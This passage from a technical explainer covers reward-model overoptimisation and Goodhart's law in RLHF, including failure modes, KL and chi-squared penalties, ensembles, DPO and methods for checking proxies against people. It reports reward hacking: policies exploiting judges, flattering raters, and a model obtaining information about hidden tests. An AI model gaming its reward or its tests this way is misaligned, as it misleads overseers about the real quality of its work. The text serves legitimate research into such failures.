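| 6 | −3 | 6 | 9 |

Between $L = 0$ and $L = 2$, longer responses are better, so the proxy correctly ranks any two responses of equal $q$. Beyond $L = 2$, adding length raises the proxy's score but lowers the true value. By $L = 4$ the extra length has no net benefit, and at $L = 6$ the response is 3 points worse than one with no extra length. More labels near $L = 0$ would hardly help, because they would mostly confirm that longer is better there.

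Manheim and Garrabrant call this version of the problem model insufficiency, because the proxy is too simple a formula for the true relationship. In another version, the relationship changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. The equivalent in labelling would be an AI judge that receives only the first 2,000 words of each response. Its scores could be excellent for short responses but would not reflect anything after the cut-off in long ones.

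Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure caused most of the decline in their experiments. In other work with a similar setup, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

### Causal failure: producing the sign without its cause

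A feature can predict quality without contributing to it. Suppose forum answers with links to sources usually get more votes because people who know a subject tend to add links. Someone who picks the existing answer with the most links will often get one written by a knowledgeable person. But a policy trained on those votes can add links without otherwise improving its answers.

The proxy fails here even when the number of links stays within the normal range. In the length example, the first additions improved the response, but the links the policy adds never do. Manheim and Garrabrant explain this as the difference between selecting cases and intervening in them. Links correlate with knowledge in answers that people wrote for their own reasons, but the correlation breaks when training changes the number of links directly.

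*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this widening gap by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that earned reward in the preference data. If the two occur together less often in deployment than in that data, optimising the reward can lower the share of acceptable outputs.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a related mistake, in which the proxy rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal. For instance, annotators might give a technical-support model credit for asking a diagnostic question because such questions often lead to a repair. In the paper's main example, the agent earns a large reward for reaching the final goal but must then wait a long time before it can earn more. If the proxy also gives a small reward for the intermediate step, the agent scores best by staying at that step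 and never reaching the goal.

### Adversarial failure: when someone works against the measure

Adversarial failure happens when someone exploits the measure for goals that differ from the developer's. Suppose a labelling company pays a bonus to annotators who often agree with the majority. An annotator who guesses that most people will pick the longer one can earn the bonus without reading either response. If enough annotators do this, the agreement rate rises while the labels get worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a Cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

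The policy itself can also act as an adversary against the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in 2022 because their models weren't capable of it, and they warned that their findings might not hold for models that were. METR has since detected GPT-5.6 Sol obtaining information about hidden tests. A policy can also learn to exploit a rater's weakness without having goals of its own, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including flattering the raters. This probably happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

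### Rare, very large errors and the KL penalty

The noise formula assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens without that assumption. In their model, the proxy score is the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

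$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

A power law such as $P(X>x) = 1/x^3$ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

The following example shows how heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. A policy matches the starting model, except that responses with an error above $x$ are more common and make up a fraction $10/x$ of its output. This raises its average score by at least 10 points for every threshold in the table. The last two columns give the resulting KL divergence under two error distributions.

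| Threshold $x$ | Share of output above it | KL if $P(X>x)=1/x^3$ | KL if $P(X>x)=e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, the policy can gain its 10 points with almost no KL divergence by producing ever more extreme errors ever more rarely. Extreme errors are so improbable under the exponential distribution that making them common enough to gain the same 10 points always requires a KL divergence of about 10.

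Kwa and colleagues proved the general result for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. Some policy reaches any target score within any KL limit, however small. If true value is light-tailed, the average true value of such policies gets no better than the starting model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. The researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows only that training brings no benefit.

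The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence. A developer can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but the cap introduces a new error when extreme values are genuine, as with the profits of a stock-trading agent.

If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. The researchers found the same contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed error when they kept only responses that scored above a rising threshold, although this required slightly stronger assumptions about the tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse outcome for some heavy-tailed errors. If the error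 follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, the highest-scoring responses tend to get worse as their scores rise.

The independence condition matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses. Responses within one point of average get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but more than 99 percent of the responses with proxy scores above 4 are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality of responses above it tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better mediocre responses need smaller errors to pass. Average quality would rise without limit if these errors were independent of quality.

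Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found in 1 percent of its responses would gain less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models are now old. Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall with similar kinds of reward model, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true value in practice. In the length example they do, because the proxy's errors are largest for the worst responses.

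### Proxies that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward, which would make it safe under any amount of optimisation. They proved that when policies may give their actions any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is useless for training.

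A proxy can rank every pair of responses correctly and still get the differences in value wrong. For example, it might score three responses 3, 1 and 0 when their true values are 3, 2 and 0.

| Policy | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the middle response | 2 | 1 |
| Gives the best and the worst response equally often | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value, even though the proxy agrees with people on all three pairs. Labels that record only which response won don't show how much better it was, so they can't rule out this kind of mistake.

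The requirement is less severe for a finite set of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A language model, however, can adjust its probabilities continuously, so its set of possible policies is infinite. The theorem still applies even if we consider only the policies with nearly the best proxy score.

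Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. In the three-response example, a policy that kept improving its proxy score would eventually always give the best response, so a temporary loss would do no lasting harm. A hackable proxy therefore doesn't always fail. However, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that true reward rises and then falls with high probability across a wide range of environments and proxies.

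### When a correlated proxy still helps

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding standard, requiring only that the proxy correlate with true reward on what the starting policy does. It counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the starting one. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars influence traffic on a highway. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys while the cars drive like people. Optimising speed alone led the cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

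Their main theorem limits how much true reward can be lost. For a model that gives single responses, it can be written as

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

$G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ are the gains over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38. If the policy moves until $\chi^2$ is 9, a proxy gain of 1.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because the subtracted term grows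 from 0.6 to 1.8.

The theorem also requires that the new policy never give a response the starting policy could not have given. If the starting policy never gives responses with $L = 6$, a high correlation near $L = 0$ provides no guarantee about those responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising $\chi^2$ instead of KL because it rises much faster when a policy makes very improbable responses common. In the power-law example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but would raise $\chi^2$ from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A $\chi^2$ penalty would therefore discourage the strategy that a KL penalty allows.

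In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With a KL penalty the score rose to 16.81, and with a $\chi^2$ penalty it rose to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, but the difference between them is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Both scores are for the best penalty strength for each method. Finding that strength requires the true reward, which a developer working with real users can't compute.

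Choosing what to penalise matters more in tasks with many steps, because small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations. In another simulation, a policy chose insulin doses using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalising changes in dose alone did not improve on the starting policy, but penalising changes in both the doses and the glucose levels patients reached reduced the loss by about a third.

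### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must convey about people's preferences before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider rewards for outcomes, not for the actions that lead to them, and prove that the required information $I$, in bits, satisfies

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

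$V^\dagger$ is the lowest average true value that counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true value when the agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. The divergence compares two biased coins with these chances of heads. The number $p$ is the best average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. When $p$ is small, a proxy must identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

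For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p$ is one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits about people's preferences. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for a coding agent that runs an organisation's software could be billions of times the information needed to describe one outcome.

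The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is usually false because people tend to judge similar responses similarly, which is why reward models work. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but still none between groups. The theorems also assume an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy perfectly. They are therefore more useful as a warning about very capable optimisers than as an estimate of how many labels a chatbot needs.

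Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if the optimisation is weak enough. The law establishes that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, but a developer still has to find them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the amount of optimisation directly to the number of comparisons $M$. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, the largest possible true gain is

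$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is now the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons can support a KL divergence of about 7.6. Beyond that, further movement can't raise the limit on true gain. A million comparisons raise this figure to 9.9 and the largest possible gain by 14 percent, so collecting ten times as many labels justifies only slightly more optimisation.

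### Why average agreement can't certify a proxy

Two proxies described above show that an agreement rate is a poor guide to the results of training. The noisy grades with equal variances rank a random pair of responses correctly only 75 percent of the time, yet choosing the highest-graded of 1,000 responses still yields one about 2.3 standard deviations above average. The reward model with one rare blind spot is right on at least 99.8 percent of pairs, but the same procedure returns a faulty response 63 percent of the time.

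An agreement rate measured on the starting model's responses weights each response by how likely that model is to produce it. Training changes these probabilities, and raises them most for the responses with the highest proxy scores. Whether a proxy is safe to optimise therefore depends on how its errors are distributed, whether the policy can learn to produce responses that the proxy scores wrongly, and how far training will move the policy. A test set drawn from the starting model gives some information about how the errors are distributed, but almost none about the other two factors.

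The same limits apply to reward models trained on human-validated labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments measure only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, not the second gap between those labels and what people intend. A reward model that reproduced every annotator's choice would close the first gap, but optimising it would still favour responses that exploit what annotators overlook, such as the wrong but persuasive arguments that Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved.

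## How much true quality is lost in experiments

Theory explains why true quality can fall during optimisation, but it doesn't predict when the fall begins or how large it is. Stiennon and colleagues found where quality began to fall for one reward model by asking annotators to judge policies trained to different KL divergences. Doing the same for dozens of reward models would take far more human judgements than most research groups can afford.

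### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by treating the scores of the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

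A gold model can score as many responses as the computing budget allows. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built a similar experiment from open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all, in about 700 hours of GPU time.

The drawback of measuring quality with a gold model is that the model's mistakes count as correct. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 samples (gold score 0.48), a muddled sentence about a tornado from 100 samples (−0.34), and a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles from 30,000 samples (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which most people would say is the right answer.

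### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score, $R$, followed a simple curve for each method of optimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ controls the initial rise, and $b$ controls how strongly further optimisation reduces that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

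For best-of-$n$ sampling with invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b = 4$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, so each distance $d$ corresponds to a number of samples $n$. At the peak, the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
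|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, 16 samples per prompt give 90 percent of the best possible gain. Using 1,000 samples, which is more than the optimum, loses only 5 percent of that gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million.

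Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ sampling can. Its gold score falls more slowly with distance, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning requires a much larger divergence for the same improvement. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

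The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it can't be right there. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

### What changes the size of the loss

With 90,000 training labels and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the constant $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so gold scores peaked higher with larger proxies. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak for other proxy sizes.

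Above about 2,000 comparisons, more labels also improved proxies of every size, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Below that, all of them did little better than chance on the test pairs, and optimising against them gained little. Training for four passes over the same labels instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as many labels raised it substantially.

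Policy size made less difference than the researchers expected. They compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overstated its quality by about the same amount. One might have expected a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner.

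With a KL penalty, policies reached higher proxy scores than unpenalised policies at the same KL divergence, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the formula adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gain. With the invented constants above and $d = 10$, the gain is 4.2 with one round and 7.7 with four. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. It must fail at some point, because it implies that the gain grows without limit as rounds are added.

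### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tested whether gold scores follow their theoretical limit on true gain, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In simplified form, that limit grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence.

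If $\log M$ is the smaller term, the number of labels limits the attainable gain. Going from a thousand labels to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the attainable gain rises by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, or about 41 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the simplified form leaves out the share of responses that suit a given prompt. If that share is 1 percent, the full formula's limit rises by 80 percent over the same range.

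The measurements clearly show diminishing returns, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$ and 57 percent for a straight line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted significantly better than $\log M$ only for the two larger proxies, and only with noiseless labels. The fitted curves also have a free starting level, so they don't imply a 41 percent rise on their own. The general pattern held when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

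Aouad and colleagues increased the number of labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider range of topics rather than from more labels. They also used the gold scores to find the best amount of optimisation for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a trained policy, since they simulated the policy by reweighting sampled responses.

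### Several reward models instead of one

If a policy exploits one reward model's mistakes, a second model's scores might reveal them. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

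In an invented example, four of the five models overrate response P, while all five agree on response Q. The last column subtracts half the variance.

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Response Q | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean selects P and the other two rules select Q. The cautious rules can also reject a good response because one model scores it too low.

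Coste and colleagues ran the test with accurate gold labels and again with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with accurate labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

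In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which limited how much the policy improved.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On summaries, for example, the smallest models averaged 65.8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

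Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, unlike those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. But some faults remained in every ensemble because all its members made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, policies trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

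The different labels may explain part of the difference between the two results. Coste and colleagues used a gold model's scores as the measure of true quality, so any bias the proxies learned from that model counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at the outputs and could recognise a shared bias as a fault, although they also relied on models for their main scores.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding members has a limit. If each of $J$ reward models has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

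$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20 percent of a single model's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 60 percent, and adding more models can't bring it below 50 percent.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model adds two points for a confident tone. The scores would be identical if the models were unbiased and confident responses really were two points better. Looking for disagreement within the ensemble doesn't help, because every model adds the same two points. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about its errors.

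*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends training a reward model to output a probability distribution over scores, from which a developer can derive a cautious reward. The distribution may represent uncertainty better than five separate scores, but if the labels are biased, the model can still assign a high probability to wrong scores.

### DPO and similar methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the penalty strength $\beta$. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than by a gold score.

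For all three methods, this rate rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference. When the researchers allowed a lot of movement, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. The smallest policies deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the most resistant to this decline, and its largest policy showed little or none.

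Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is better. GPT-4's bias towards certain kinds of summary could also have affected where each curve peaked.

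A version of DPO that corrects for length still overoptimised, possibly more than the standard one, so length was not the only cause. The researchers also could not detect overoptimisation by checking how well a policy's implied scores predicted the preference labels, because among policies of the same size, that accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one label preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could therefore give them 50 percent each, or 1 percent each with 98 percent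 on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences missing from the data.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes applying the ensemble idea to DPO as a remedy. The method trains several policies, derives a score from each, and uses the lowest.

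Another approach is online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses and a judge labels them during training. The labels then cover what the policy currently writes, but the policy can also exploit the judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this on creative writing, with AI judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes.

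One study compared judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge produced a better policy partway through its training, when it was 79.2 percent accurate, than it did later, when it was 82.3 percent accurate. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

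The results for policy size differ from those of Gao and colleagues. Under a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at about step 320 of training for a 4-billion-parameter policy and at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy may have begun exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner, although the experiment doesn't establish why its gold rating declined.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge depends heavily on the gold model. It answers immediately, as the more successful judges do, and comes from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share their preferences. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare the policies, it chose the one trained by an immediate judge in 42 of 80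 cases, which is too close to an even split to confirm the gold model's ranking.

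## How to test a proxy against people and correct it

A developer with real users has no gold reward model to show when training has gone too far, so the developer has to ask people. The results depend heavily on which responses people judge and how the developer uses their answers.

### Four comparisons with people

To test a proxy, a developer needs a set of human labels that it does not use to train models or choose between them. Suppose a developer tests 20 reward models on the same 500 pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 75 percent. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79 percent by luck. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used its human-labelled gold set to pick the best saved version of its reward model, so accuracy on that set would overstate the model's true accuracy. All pairs from one prompt should also be on the same side of the split between training and test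 data, because otherwise the test may include responses from the training data.

The second comparison breaks agreement down by topic and difficulty. An AI judge might agree with people on 90 percent of 400 everyday requests but only 55 percent of 100 medical questions. Its overall agreement rate would be 83 percent, even though it is little better than a coin flip on medicine. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that such unevenness can bias an evaluation, and extends its correction method to treat different kinds of output separately. Each group needs enough labels, because an agreement rate of 80 percent measured on 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points.

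Neither comparison can reveal faults that become common only after training, so people also need to judge the trained model's outputs. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one rare kind of faulty response, a test set of 500 random pairs would contain about one such response, while a person who read 20 responses selected by best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 1{,}000$ would see about 13.

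The last comparison is between the gain the proxy predicts and the gain people report. The Bradley-Terry model converts a difference in score into a predicted win rate. In this invented example, the difference is the same on every prompt, and people compare each saved version of a policy with the starting model.

| Saved version | Gain in proxy score | Win rate the proxy predicts | Win rate people report |
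|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 60% | 59% |
| Middle | 0.9 | 71% | 66% |
| Late | 1.5 | 82% | 57% |

The proxy favours the late version, but people like it less than the middle one. With 500 human comparisons per version, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the drop from 66 to 57 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who uses these human labels to pick the middle version needs new ones for an unbiased estimate of its quality.

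### Agreement and performance in three simulated tasks

A low agreement rate doesn't always lead to a worse policy. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with scripted ones on three tasks in which a simulated figure learns to stand, walk or run. The scripted labeller always chose the clip that scored higher under the task's programmed reward. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't tell.

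Training included ten rounds of labelling, each using clips of the current policy's behaviour. In the first round, both kinds of labeller judged the same clips. The table gives each policy's score as a fraction of the score of a policy trained directly on the programmed reward.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels that matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
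| Score after one round, scripted labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score after the last round, human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average score after the last round, scripted labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and scripted labels agreed least on running, yet the first-round scores were closest there. Part of the disagreement arose because people often recorded ties and the scripted labeller never did. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these weaker preferences helped the human-trained policies early on, when most of the figure's movements were close to random and neither clip was a good example.

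Agreement among people was no better a guide. Its kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 during training, but the human-trained policies still fell behind after the last round. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement gave scores of 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for randomly chosen pairs.

The scripted labels' late advantage comes partly from the study's design, because the same programmed reward produced those labels and scored the final policies. People may have rewarded something else. The policy they trained to walk learned to run instead, with both feet leaving the ground.

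These numbers don't carry over to language models, where no formula defines a good answer. Both labellers also kept judging the policy's latest behaviour, which corrects a reward model's errors as they appear, while many preference datasets for language models are fixed before training. The lesson about agreement probably still applies, because Lee and colleagues found something similar in summarisation, where the less accurate of two reward models produced the better policy. The late divergence is another reason to collect human labels throughout training.

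### What a reward model has learned to reward

An agreement rate shows how often a reward model differs from people but not why. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, look for the reasons with a measure called feature imprint. They mark each response for features such as harmlessness or eloquence, then fit a regression to the reward model's scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

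Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha$ is a separate baseline for each prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The imprint $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

The researchers applied this to an open reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Suppose two replies differ only in that one is harmless but plain and the other is eloquent but harmful. By these estimates, the earlier model would score the harmful reply 2.25 points higher, and the later model would score the harmless one 1.28 points higher. After training, the model had the intended preference, but eloquence could still raise a reply's score.

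The later model also scored the rejected response higher in 26 percent of HH-RLHF's pairs. In 8 percent of all pairs, the model agreed with the human label before this training but not afterwards.

To test whether tone itself mattered, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1 percent of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 percent. The odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13 percent when the rewrite made the chosen response less positive. Rewriting tests a feature more directly than regression, where a feature can have a large coefficient only because it tends to occur with something the researchers didn't include.

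GPT-4 Turbo, rather than people, labeled the features, and Revel and colleagues found that some of its labels were unstable when other models repeated the task. When GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs by helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with the human choice on 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34 percent of those that the reward model got wrong both times. The two models may make the same errors in assessing these qualities, or the human labels may be wrong, as Yeh, Tao and colleagues found for many disputed labels in the same dataset. Developers can use feature imprint to identify features to investigate, but people still have to decide whether those features should earn a higher reward.

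### Correcting an average with a small human sample

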